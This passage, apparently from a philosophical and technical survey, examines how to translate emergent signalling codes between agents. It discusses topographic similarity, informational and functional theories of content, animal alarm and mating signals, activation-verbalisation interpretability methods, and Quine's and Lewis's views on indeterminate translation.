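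Nobody knows the correct translations of an emergent code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial codes with known parts and on human language. Given English captions and lists of the objects in each photograph, it correctly matched "cat" with cats. But it also matched "bride" with the combination of a dining table and a tie, presumably because the lists had no entry for brides. An English speaker would spot this mistake immediately, but researchers could miss a similar one in an emergent code.

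### What topographic similarity leaves out

Researchers often summarise a code with a single number, its topographic similarity. This is the rank correlation between the distances among situations and the distances among their signals. It is 1 if more similar situations always have more similar signals. The method is like Bouchacourt and Baroni's comparison of two agents' activations, but it compares situations with signals.

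The table shows two codes for four situations. The distance between two situations is the number of properties that differ, and the distance between two signals is the number of symbols that differ.

| Situation | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1-3 | 1-3 |
| Red square | 1-4 | 2-4 |
| Blue circle | 2-3 | 1-4 |
| Blue square | 2-4 | 2-3 |

Both codes identify every situation perfectly, but the topographic similarity is 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The parts of a signal can have simple translations even when the score is low. In the second code, the first symbol is 1 for every circle and 2 for every square. The second symbol is harder to put into English, because 3 means "red circle or blue square". It would be easy to translate into a language with a word for that combination.

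Like mutual information, a high score doesn't show which symbol goes with which property, and it doesn't account for the receiver.

Results from trained agents show the same gap. Vanderplaetse and colleagues' agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on a set of photographs of people, animals and round objects, with a topographic similarity close to 0. The researchers calculated the distance between two photographs from their own list of properties, so the agents may have used properties that weren't on it. Boldt and Mortensen found no obvious relation between topographic similarity and the number of properties each part of a signal stood for. Of the five codes, the one with the lowest similarity, 0.04, came closest to one property per part, with an average of 1.01.

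### Familiar words with new uses

Messages from language-model agents may need translation even when they are written in English. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so if using a familiar word in an unusual way led to better results, training could make that use more common, and a reader might not notice.

Training changes which words models use. In *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a model learned to write out its reasoning without direct guidance on vocabulary. Words such as "premise" and "explanation" became more common in its reasoning than in the reference answers, and the paper calls this a distinct "language of reasoning". This is a change in frequency, and "premise" may have kept its usual meaning. Not every characteristic word comes from this training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) argues that reasoning models inherited their use of "Wait".

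There is still no clear evidence that reinforcement learning has given a familiar word a new meaning. Researchers could look for it with a test based on Andreas and colleagues' measure, calculating the mismatch between the situations in which a model writes "premise" and those in which people do. If people's use of another English word matched the model's use of "premise" more closely, the meaning of "premise" would have shifted. Researchers could then replace "premise" with that word in the model's reasoning and check whether the model's answer stayed the same.

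A new use of a word is easier to study when researchers create it deliberately. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a model that learns an invented word and then explains in English what the word makes it do. In one prompt, researchers ask the model for a description that would cause the same behaviour if used as an instruction. They can then test the description by substituting it for the word and comparing the responses. A match would show that the description works for this model, though perhaps for reasons a human reader wouldn't guess.

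### Describing activations in text

Other researchers train language models to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the input of another and trains the second model to answer questions about them. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the text that produced the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that such decoders may not generalise well beyond the kinds of activations and questions they learned from. This could make them unreliable for reading the vectors that Wu and Zhu's models exchange.

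In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together without question-answer pairs. The first turns an activation into an English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. This is a signalling game in which the activation is the situation and the description is the signal.

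When one model describes an activation in English and a second reconstructs the activation from that description, the method has the same symmetry as Lewis's game. If the first model wrote "red" whenever the activation encoded blue and "blue" whenever it encoded red, the second could learn to reverse the swap and reconstruct the activation perfectly from a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this risk by first training both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation. They also penalise the first model for moving too far from its initial style of writing. These measures favour ordinary English, but the reconstruction score doesn't depend on it.

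Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. They report that for three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. This figure measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, not whether the claims in the text are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier decoder whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

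A stronger check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one case that Šekrst and Geld discuss, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that "rabbit" and "mouse" had roughly their usual meanings in the descriptions. It is weaker evidence that "intention" did, since the same edit could also change a mere tendency to produce "rabbit".

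Researchers also need to check that a description came from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, a decoder could do as well without the activation, given only the text that the original model had read. A correct answer on those tasks doesn't show that the decoder used the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder questions, such as what the native language of an English essay's writer is. The researchers know the answer, but the essay doesn't state it.

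It is also hard to tell why a decoder never mentions a property. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what a decoder can put into words. The activation may not encode the property, or the decoder may not have learned to express it. A probe for the property can help distinguish these cases, but only if researchers think to test for it.

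## What theories of content say about a fully known signalling system

A translation assigns a signal a meaning but does not establish which facts make that meaning correct. *Animal metasemantics* (Gasparri, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. One theory states a signal's content, for example that a predator is probably nearby. Another identifies the facts that give the signal that content, such as the mental states of the animals that use it or the past successes it led to. People who agree on all the observations can still disagree about which facts those are. A system simple enough to describe completely shows how much their answers can differ.

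### An alarm call with nothing hidden

In one example, a sentry and a forager share every gain and loss. The sentry hears any rustling in the grass and calls each time, but it cannot tell whether a snake or the wind is causing it. The forager hears only the call. It climbs a tree after a call and otherwise keeps feeding. Each of them loses 1 point when the forager climbs, because it stops feeding, and 15 points when a snake finds it on the ground.

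| Situation | How often | Sentry | Forager | Payoff | Payoff if the forager had stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 5% | calls | climbs | −1 | −15 |
| Wind | 20% | calls | climbs | −1 | 0 |
| Quiet | 75% | silent | feeds | 0 | 0 |

The pair loses 0.25 points per occasion on average. Without calls, the forager's best policy would be to stay on the ground, which loses 0.75. Neither agent could do better by changing only its own rule. After a call there is a one-in-five chance of a snake, so staying down would lose 3 points on average instead of 1. Selection or training would therefore keep both rules.

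The table fully describes what these agents do, yet "snake", "rustling grass", "snake or wind" and "climb" are all reasonable translations of the call.

### Content as a change in probabilities

Skyrms (2010), in *The flow of information in signaling games*, defines a signal's informational content, which he presents as a generalisation of the philosopher's idea of a proposition. The content is a list with one entry for each situation:

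log₂ [P(situation | signal) / P(situation)].

An entry is positive if the situation is more likely given the signal, negative if it is less likely, and minus infinity if the signal rules it out. Mutual information gives a single number for a whole code, whereas this list shows which situations a particular signal indicates.

For example, 85.6 per cent of the recorded successes with MacLennan's symbol 4 were for situation 6 and 14.4 per cent were for situation 7. Across all symbols, those situations made up 16.3 and 5.9 per cent of successes. The entries are therefore log₂(0.856/0.163), or 2.4 bits, for situation 6 and log₂(0.144/0.059), or 1.3 bits, for situation 7. The entries for the other six situations are minus infinity.

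These figures are based only on successful acts, which makes a large difference. Each of the eight situations had a prior probability of 12.5 per cent. Using that prior raises the entry for situation 6 to 2.8 bits and lowers the entry for situation 7 to 0.2. This is only a partial correction, because the 85.6 and 14.4 per cent also leave out failures. Counting every emission would complete the correction and might replace some of the minus infinities with finite numbers.

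When a signal rules out some situations, we can summarise its content in words. On MacLennan's counts, symbol 4 means "situation 6 or 7". Skyrms treats such propositional content as a special case, because a signal that changes the probabilities of situations without ruling any out still has informational content. The philosopher Fred Dretske took a stricter view in 1981. As Shea and colleagues explain, he held that a signal can mean that a situation holds only if it raises the probability of that situation to 1, so symbol 4 could not mean "situation 6".

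The sentry's call raises the probability of a snake from 5 to 20 per cent and that of wind from 20 to 80 per cent. Each becomes four times as likely, so both entries are 2 bits. On Skyrms's account, the call points towards a snake and towards wind equally.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have changed. If snakes were present on only 1 per cent of occasions and a call still made them four times as likely, staying on the ground would lose the forager 0.6 points on average. The best response would then change to ignoring the call, even though the call raises the probability of snakes by the same factor as before.

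Godfrey-Smith suggests taking the content to be the list of probabilities after the signal, which for the call is 20 per cent snake, 80 per cent wind and 0 per cent quiet. This has its own drawback, since even a signal that changes no probabilities has such a list. Shea and colleagues, who use the same list, stipulate that such a signal has no informational content. Godfrey-Smith would allow it some if other signals could have changed the probabilities. For example, a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain is informative even where it rains on half of all days, because the forecaster might have given a different figure.

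### Why informational content is never false

Suppose the sentry sometimes calls when the grass is quiet. The probability of quiet after a call is then no longer zero, so the content of the call is no longer "snake or wind", and these calls are not false. Every use of a signal counts towards the statistics that fix its content, so no use can contradict that content. In the same way, if simorgs began to emit symbol 4 in situation 2, the symbol would mean "situation 2, 6 or 7".

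For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation when it lowers the probability of the actual situation or raises the probability of another one. By this standard, every call the sentry makes contains misinformation, including the calls that save the forager. Each call raises the probability of both a snake and wind, when only one of them is present. Misinformation in this sense measures how imprecise a signal is.

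Godfrey-Smith proposes measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth as −log₂ P(actual situation | signal). This distance is 0 if the signal makes the actual situation certain, and it grows as that situation becomes less likely given the signal. For the sentry's call, it is 0.3 bits when the wind is blowing and 2.3 bits when there is a snake, so the call is closer to the truth in the case most people would call a false alarm. The measure works well as a score for forecasts, but it doesn't identify the errors that matter to the forager.

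Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation. Isaac (2018) argues that an account of meaning based on Shannon's theory suggests a new perspective on it. One simple response is to fix the probabilities over a chosen period and judge later uses against them. If the sentry never called in quiet grass during that period, a later call there would be false. But someone has to choose the period, and a different choice can make the same call part of the signal's meaning instead of an error.

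### Content from what kept the signal in use

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's content is the condition under which the receiver's response succeeds in the way that explains why the signalling persisted. Such theories are called teleosemantic because they base meaning on function or purpose. Shea and colleagues name David Papineau's as another, and credit Dretske's later work with the same insight.

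Over 100 occasions, the forager climbs five times because of a snake and 20 times because of the wind. The snake climbs save 14 points each, or 70 in total, and the wind climbs waste 1 point each. The snake occasions explain why the agents keep calling and climbing, so on this theory the call means "snake", even though it is false four times in five. The theory therefore allows error, and a signal can be worth keeping even if it is usually wrong. The signals of the mismatched pair in Lewis's game have no content of this kind, however much information they carry.

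The standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. The frog's eye is the sender and the circuit that controls its tongue is the receiver. The eye sends the same signal for flies, other insects and pellets that an experimenter flicks past. The signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark thing".

"Small dark thing" describes what sets off the signal. But snapping at small dark things helped the frog's ancestors only when the things were nutritious, so "food" is the better reading under a theory that bases content on the receiver's success. Under that reading, the signal is false when a pellet sets it off. "Fly" fits less well, because a beetle would also have fed the frog and a poisonous fly would not.

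One objection is that the frog's eye is working properly when it responds to a pellet, since any healthy frog's eye would do the same. If the eye's job is to detect small dark things, the signal is true and only the snap is a failure. The history of selection doesn't clearly support either answer. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly and nearly every fly was food, it is equally correct to say that selection favoured frogs that snapped at small dark things, at flies or at food. Dretske's later theory, on which a signal represents what it has the function of indicating, leaves much the same choice, because in that pond the signal indicated all three.

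A snap also succeeds only if the insect is within reach and doesn't carry a deadly parasite. If the content included every condition for success, the signal would mean "reachable, nutritious, parasite-free insect", which few people would accept. The theory therefore needs a way to separate the content from the background conditions.

The same questions apply to the sentry's call. If climbing also protects the forager from wild dogs, the call might mean "danger on the ground". If we focus on what the sentry can detect, the call might mean "rustling grass", in which case it is never false.

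### Functional content

Shea and colleagues represent a signal's function as a list of numbers that they can compare with its informational content. A signal has this functional content only if selection is keeping the signalling at an equilibrium, where neither agent would gain by changing its rule alone. The receiver must also respond differently to that signal than to at least one other. Strictly speaking, the equilibrium condition excludes symbol 4, because the simorgs' scores were still rising when MacLennan counted its uses.

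We first calculate each agent's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always does the one act that is best for the receiver. For each situation in which the sender uses the signal, we subtract each agent's baseline from its payoff. If either agent fails to beat its baseline, the entry for that situation is 0. Otherwise, the entry is the smaller of the two agents' gains multiplied by the probability of that situation given the signal. Finally, we divide every entry by the total so that they add up to 1.

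A half-way code in Lewis's game shows how functional content can differ from informational content. Situations A, B and C are equally likely, the sender uses the same signal for B and C, and the receiver always responds to it with the act for C. The informational content of the shared signal is "B or C". Without signals, the receiver would be right one time in three, so the baseline payoff is 1/3. When the shared signal is sent, the payoff is 1 in C and 0 in B. Only the payoff in C is above the baseline, so the signal's functional content is C alone, and the signal is false whenever the sender uses it in B.

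If the receiver instead does the act for C 60 per cent of the time and the act for B 40 per cent, it does better than the baseline in both situations. The gains are 0.27 for C and 0.07 for B, which makes the functional content 0.8 for C and 0.2 for B. The sender's rule hasn't changed, so the informational content is still an even split. Functional content depends on what the receiver does as well as on when the sender signals.

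Shea and colleagues also apply their definition to a game with three equally likely situations but only two signals. The agents share these payoffs.

| Situation | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender uses one signal for situations 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 1. The sender uses the other signal for situation 3, and the receiver responds with act 3. Without signals, the best single act is act 3, which earns 4 on average. Act 1 earns 7 in situation 1 but 4 in situation 2, which doesn't beat the baseline. The functional content of the shared signal is therefore situation 1, although its informational content is "situation 1 or 2".

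Situation 2 probably shouldn't drop out completely. If the sender used the other signal in situation 2, the receiver would respond with act 3 and both agents would get 0 instead of 4. The payoff of 4 therefore helps keep the sender's rule in place, and functional content is supposed to capture that kind of contribution. The formula misses this contribution because it compares payoffs with what the agents would get without signals, not with what the sender would get from a different signal.

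The formula works less well for the sentry's call. The baseline is −0.75, and the payoff for climbing is −1 even when there is a snake, so the payoff never exceeds the baseline and the call has no functional content. Yet Shea and colleagues give the vervet monkey's snake call as a simple case in which the content is "Snake!". The call gets no content because the formula compares the payoff in a bad situation with an average taken mostly over good ones.

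We could instead compare each payoff with what the best uninformed act would have earned in the same situation. With a snake, climbing earns −1 and staying down earns −15. With wind, climbing earns −1 and staying down earns 0. Climbing then does better only when there is a snake, so the content is "snake". But in the game with two signals, this comparison changes the shared signal's functional content to "situation 1 or 2", because in situation 2 the response to the shared signal earns 4 where act 3 would have earned 0.

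Shea and colleagues themselves suggest a more local baseline for games in which signals are so costly that both agents would be better off without them. They leave that problem unresolved and don't claim that their formula is final. Their informal definition, based on which situations help to stabilise the agents' behaviour, handles the alarm call without difficulty. The examples suggest that the idea of functional content is sound but its exact value depends on the choice of baseline.

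### Lies and half-truths

Functional content is most useful when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. Shea and colleagues adapt a game in which males signal their quality to females. A male gets 2 points if he mates and 1 if he doesn't. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. A high-quality male loses ¼ of a point by sending the signal for high quality, and a low-quality male loses ½.

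In one equilibrium, every high-quality male sends the costly signal, some low-quality males send it too, and females accept half of the males that send it. If a third of males are high-quality, half of the low-quality males send the signal, so it raises the probability that a male is high-quality from 1/3 to 1/2. It rules out neither type, so its informational content doesn't amount to a proposition. Its functional content is the proposition that the male is high-quality, because only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than the baseline payoff of 1. The signal is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it.

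On this account, deception occurs when a false signal leads the receiver to do something that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the female refuses a low-quality male, he has only attempted to deceive her. The sentry's false alarms are not deceptive, because both agents lose a point from them.

The female gains nothing overall from responding to the signal. When she accepts half of the senders, her average payoff is 1, the same as if she refused them all, because her gains from honest signals only offset her losses from dishonest ones. The honest signals still explain why selection doesn't eliminate her response, but a signal can have "content" in this sense without benefiting its receiver on average.

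Skyrms uses the term "deception" more broadly. In one of his games, the sender uses the same signal in situations 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with an act that earns the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in both. If the receiver knew which situation it was in, it could earn 10 with a different act, but the sender would then get only 2. Skyrms calls the signal deceptive because it raises the probability of a situation that isn't the actual one. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means "situation 1 or 2", which is true, and that withholding detail is different from deceiving.

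His reply relies on distinguishing uses that maintain a signal from uses that would undermine it if they became more common. Some fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. If most such signals came from predators, males would presumably stop responding. In Skyrms's game, by contrast, the signal's use in each situation supports the equilibrium equally.

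Birch (2014), *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems*, defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable state in which the sender uses different signals for different situations. If a noisy sender uses x in nine out of ten A situations and one out of ten B situations, x can mean A, and its uses in B are false. But the mating game has no separating equilibrium with the costs given above. If females accepted every male that sent the costly signal, low-quality males would gain 1 point and lose ½ by sending it, so they would all send it. Birch's rule could therefore be applied only by referring to a different game. He accepts that applying his account to real signalling involves serious difficulties, though perhaps not insuperable ones.

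The sender's and receiver's interests can also differ so much that a signal has no single functional content. Shea and colleagues discuss a game in which one signal covers situations 1 and 2. The receiver's response benefits the sender only in situation 1 and the receiver only in situation 2, so they record a separate content for each agent. They also consider saying that the agents share an interest in "situation 1 or 2", but have found no rule for merging situations that avoids making every half-way code look perfect.

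Researchers could describe all these games in terms of costs and payoffs without using the word "false". Gasparri suggests that they should apply a semantic term to animal signals only if it explains or describes something that a neutral term would miss. "False" arguably passes this test in the mating game, because it distinguishes the uses of a signal that depend on other males' honesty, and theorists already speak of senders that "lie". The word is less useful for describing a perfect code, which has no errors.

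### Coordination without separate meanings

In *Information and Meaning* (2004), Grim, St. Denis and Kokalis reject an assumption behind these theories, that a signal has meaning because it stands in the right relation to the right object. They describe three traditional versions, in which the object is a thing in the world, an idea in someone's head, or something abstract that is neither physical nor mental. They place MacLennan and Burghardt's work under the first version because it takes a symbol's meaning to be the situation it applies to. They associate the second version with researchers who measure communication by checking whether agents' internal maps or signal tables match.

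In their view, meaning is a matter of coordinated behaviour in a community, and successful coordination is the only measure of communication. They compare the search for meanings to the old belief that living bodies contain a spark that dead ones lack. They argue that biologists made progress when they began to treat life as a property of organisms that develop over time. So their simulation has no component labelled as the meaning of a sound.

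Kondylidis and colleagues trained pairs of agents that succeeded without a shared vocabulary. If coordination is the only measure of communication, as this view holds, these agents communicate perfectly and never misunderstand each other.

It is less helpful about error. When wind causes the rustling, the sentry calls and the forager climbs, just as they do when a snake causes it, so nothing in their pattern of behaviour distinguishes the two calls. Grim and colleagues allow that signals can go wrong, as when an individual responds to a sound from a community with a different code, but that is a mismatch between two users rather than between a signal and the world. To call the wind case a mistake, we have to add that climbing pays only when there is a snake, which brings back the idea of function.

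The view also doesn't provide a translation. "Snake", "rustling grass" and "climb" each describe part of the coordinated behaviour, and the view gives no reason to choose one of them as the meaning. A supporter could look for the English expression with the most similar role, which might be "Look out!", but the match would be loose because people use it to warn of many dangers and respond to it in many ways. Grim and colleagues don't claim that their theory is complete. They accept that meaning may be several things that need overlapping theories, which makes their view easier to combine with the others than their criticism of relations suggests.

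### Reports and commands

The call could be a report ("there's a snake") or a command ("climb"). Grim and colleagues note that MacLennan and Burghardt motivated their experiments with a story about animals cooperating to bring down large prey. In that story, a symbol could mean "prey here", "come and help" or both.

Skyrms's measure applies to acts as well as situations. The forager climbs on 25 per cent of all occasions and always climbs after a call, so the call carries log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, of information in favour of climbing. For symbol 4, MacLennan's matrix can't separate information about acts from information about situations, because its figures for acts 6 and 7 are the same as those for situations 6 and 7.

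Godfrey-Smith doubts that a receiver gets information about acts from a signal, since the forager has no use for news about how likely it is to climb. He thinks it makes more sense to treat the signal as imperative, telling the receiver what to do. Millikan argues that simple signals describe the world and direct the receiver at once, and she calls them "pushmi-pullyu" signs. On her view, the sentry's call would mean something like "snake, so climb", with neither half more basic.

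A signal can also be more of a report than a command, or the reverse. Lewis distinguished the two by which agent has discretion. A signal is a report if it depends only on what the sender observes and the receiver has to decide what to do about it, and a command if the sender decides what the receiver should do and the receiver simply does it. The sentry and the forager both follow fixed rules, so neither has discretion and Lewis's test gives no reason to prefer either reading. Godfrey-Smith lists William Harms, Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman among those who have since proposed ways for a signal in such games to become purely a report or purely a command.

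Small changes to the alarm system can favour one translation of the call over another. Suppose some foragers have young and hide them after a call, while others climb. One kind of situation then leads to several acts, and each forager combines the call with what it knows about itself, so "snake" is a better translation than any single instruction. Listeners to Smith's kingbird call also respond in different ways. Now suppose instead that the sentry also calls when a flood is coming, and that all foragers climb. Several situations then lead to one act, so "climb" is a simpler translation than "snake or flood".

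Whether the signal is a report or a command affects what counts as an error. A report is false when the world isn't as it describes, while a command can't be false, though obeying it can waste effort. When the wind blows, the sentry has either made a false report or given an unhelpful order, and the forager loses 1 point either way.

### What each theory makes of the call

The table gives each theory's verdict on the sentry's call, using the same probabilities, rules and payoffs throughout.

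| Theory | Facts it needs | Verdict on the call | Can a call be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probabilities (Skyrms) | The sentry's rule and how often each situation occurs | Snake and wind each four times as likely, quiet ruled out | No, though it can carry misinformation |
| Probabilities after the signal (Godfrey-Smith) | The same | 20% snake, 80% wind | Only by degrees |
| Nearest separating equilibrium (Birch) | The same, plus the game's other stable states | "Rustling" if snake and wind count as one situation; otherwise unclear, since the sentry can't separate them | Yes, if it departs from the separating code |
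| Function (Millikan) | The forager's response and the successes that kept the signalling going | "Snake", or "danger on the ground" | Yes, four times in five |
| Functional content (Shea and colleagues) | Both rules, all payoffs and a stable equilibrium | None with the published baseline; "snake" with a baseline for each situation | Yes, where the content exists |
| Use (Grim and colleagues) | The coordinated behaviour of a community | A working alarm, with no separate object as its meaning | Only as a failure of coordination |
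| Double-faced signs (Millikan) | The same as for function | "Snake, so climb" | The report can; the command can only be unhelpful |

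## Whether knowing the whole mechanism settles what signals mean

The table for the sentry's call listed every situation, rule and payoff, yet the theories of content gave the call different meanings. This is awkward for an argument that simulated worlds seem to invite. MacLennan and Burghardt called the process in their experiment "completely transparent" when they were discussing dialects, and it is tempting to extend the remark to meaning in general:

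1. We can inspect every rule, state and event in such a world.
2. Facts of that kind fix what the signals mean.
3. So we can read off what the signals mean.

This is the argument from mechanistic transparency. Its premise is true of simulations in a way that it isn't of kingbirds. A researcher can even recover a past event in a simulation by rerunning the program with the same random numbers.

A mechanism can be fully visible and still too complex to follow. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that shows a customer, Lucie, the complete network behind her credit score of 550. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and she learns nothing from it about why she can't have a mortgage. A simorg's table has only 64 entries, so a patient reader can trace everything it does. If the argument works anywhere, it should work for simorgs, and any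 objection that remains can't be due to complexity.

### The same mechanism somewhere else

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a drinks machine, the "two-bitser", that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that he labels Q, so we might say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Some metal slugs also produce Q, and we count those cases as mistakes. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The machine responds to each coin exactly as before, and someone who examined only the machine would find no difference, but a quarter-balboa is now the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug.

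Dennett thinks the meaning of the state depends on why the machine is there. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, the first time it accepts one counts as a correct identification. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people start using it for this purpose.

We can do the same to an emergent signal. In one of Cangelosi and Parisi's runs, most networks used the signal 010 for edible mushrooms. If we changed the program so that those mushrooms subtracted energy instead of adding it, the networks would at first go on sending 010 for them, with the same weights. On Skyrms's theory, the signal would soon indicate poisonous mushrooms, because it would now occur with them. On Millikan's theory, it would still mean "edible", because it stayed in use by helping receivers feed,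 and it would now be false every time.

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson (1987) imagined a creature with no history at all. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. Davidson denied that Swampman could mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because Swampman had never learned the word in a setting that would give it that meaning.

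Defenders of theories based on history have replied to this objection in several ways. David Papineau argued in 2001 that such a theory describes what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary creature is no counterexample. But simulated worlds contain agents very like Swampman. In the two-situation game, one random agent in 16 has the table "x, y, a, b". About one in 405 of the possible weight settings for Grim and colleagues' eight-weight networks produces a perfect communicator, so a random grid of 4,096 networks should contain about ten before any training. If two of these with the same code are neighbours, one will respond to the other's sound just as a trained communicator would.

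A theory that bases meaning on past successes implies that a sound means nothing the first time it is used. We could accept this, but we would then have to say when the sound begins to mean something. Jerry Fodor raised a similar difficulty for Dretske, who held that some internal states get their content during a period of learning. Fodor asked what marks the end of that period.

### Adding the environment and the ancestry

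These cases show that we can't always tell what a signal means from an agent's table or weights alone. But a simulation also contains the environment and the agent's ancestors, so a researcher can look up when a mushroom began to subtract energy and which communicators got their weights by chance. With this information, the researcher can distinguish the two mushroom worlds, and can tell a trained communicator from its randomly generated duplicate.

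Cappelen and Dever argue that researchers have to look outside the mechanism. They compare meaning to the value of money. Examining a dollar bill's atoms, molecules and threads wouldn't show what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. Cappelen and Dever also apply externalism to AI. On this view, what people mean depends partly on their surroundings and community. For example, if two people's brains have the same organisation, but one lives among water and the other among a different clear liquid, each forms beliefs about the liquid around them.

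This supports the wider record, but Cappelen and Dever go too far when they say that studying a network's computations can never reveal its reasons. They point out that people have always explained their decisions without knowing how their brains compute. That shows such knowledge is unnecessary, but it can still be useful. For example, to learn which of the two perfect codes a pair of agents uses in Lewis's game, we need the agents' rules or a record of what those rules produced.

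Cappelen and Dever also warn that philosophers designed externalist theories for people. They note that AI systems don't have two parents, face predators or undergo random mutation. That is true of a credit-scoring network, but simorgs have two parents and mutate, and the individuals on Grim and colleagues' grid face predators. Theories based on evolutionary history should fit these agents better than they fit most AI systems.

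Even the wider record may not support the translation we want. Cangelosi and Parisi's world contains only digits and changes in energy. "Edible mushroom" is the experimenters' description, and the record supports something closer to "pattern that adds energy". MacLennan likewise describes his symbols and situations as uninterpreted numbers.

The record also doesn't show how much of a signal's history determines its meaning. Suppose the mushrooms that go with 010 become poisonous at generation 1,000, and receivers gradually evolve to avoid them. Eventually selection keeps the signal in use because it steers receivers away from those mushrooms. We could date every change in the weights and still not know when 010 began to mean "poisonous". Dennett raises the same problem about the two-bitser, which must at some point stop being a detector of quarters and become a detector of balboas.

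### Translations that fit all the facts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. "Rabbit" is the natural translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because the parts are present whenever the rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which expression means "the same". Translating that expression differently can make "undetached rabbit part" fit the speakers' answers again. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree.

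*Jochen's Intentional Automata* (Conscious Entities, 2016) describes Quine's conclusion as "radical under-determination". That term usually means that the evidence is too thin to choose between theories, one of which may still be right. Quine made the stronger claim that all the physical facts together would fit both translation manuals, so nothing makes one of them right. Simulated agents are a good test of this claim because, with a complete record, any remaining ambiguity can't be due to missing evidence.

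Lewis was more hopeful. In his paper *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he supposed that we have all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how an interpreter would discover this in practice. His answer was a set of constraints that a correct interpretation has to satisfy.

One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl should believe and want roughly what makes sense given the life he has had. His beliefs and desires should also give him good reasons for what he does. He should normally speak truthfully, and the meanings of sentences in his language should depend on their parts in a simple and uniform way. The other constraints connect what Karl believes with what he is disposed to say.

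The sentry and forager may not believe or want anything, but we can treat them as if they did and apply the constraints to two translations of the call.

| Constraint | "There's a snake" | "The grass is rustling" |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs fit the evidence | Poorly, since the sentry can't tell snakes from wind | Well |
| Desires fit the agent's life | Well, since a snake costs 15 points | Poorly, since rustling alone costs nothing |
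| Acts make sense | Yes, if the forager wants to avoid snakes | Yes, if the forager wants to avoid rustling grass |
| Signals are normally true | False four times in five | Always true |
| Meanings build up simply | No help, since there is only one signal | No help |

No single constraint settles what the call means, because the first and last constraints that apply favour "rustling" while the forager's needs favour "snake". "There may be a snake" is a better reading than either, since it fits what the sentry hears and explains why the forager should care. But it is true every time the sentry calls, so accepting it means giving up the idea that most of the calls are false alarms. Anyone who wants to keep that idea has to decide that explaining the forager's behaviour matters more than interpreting the sentry's calls as true.

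Lewis could accept some indeterminacy when no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several balance them reasonably well. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ in anything important. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

A code with parts puts more pressure on this position. Suppose agents describe four pictures with two symbols each, and consider two translations.

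| Signal | Picture | Translation P | Translation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | Red circle | red and circular | neither blue nor square |
| 1-4 | Red square | red and square | neither blue nor circular |
| 2-3 | Blue circle | blue and circular | neither red nor square |
| 2-4 | Blue square | blue and square | neither red nor circular |

Under translation P, the obvious one, the symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean "red", "blue", "circular" and "square", and putting two together means "and". Under translation Q, the same symbols mean "blue", "red", "square" and "circular", and putting two together means "neither … nor". The translations give every symbol opposite meanings, but each whole signal picks out the same picture under both. The agents therefore have the same beliefs, speak equally truthfully and have equally good reasons for their choices under either translation.

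Only simplicity can separate them. "Neither … nor" looks more complicated than "and" because we normally define it with "not". But logicians can also start from "neither … nor" and define "and" in terms of it, which makes P the more complicated one. To prefer P, we also have to assume that "and" is more basic.

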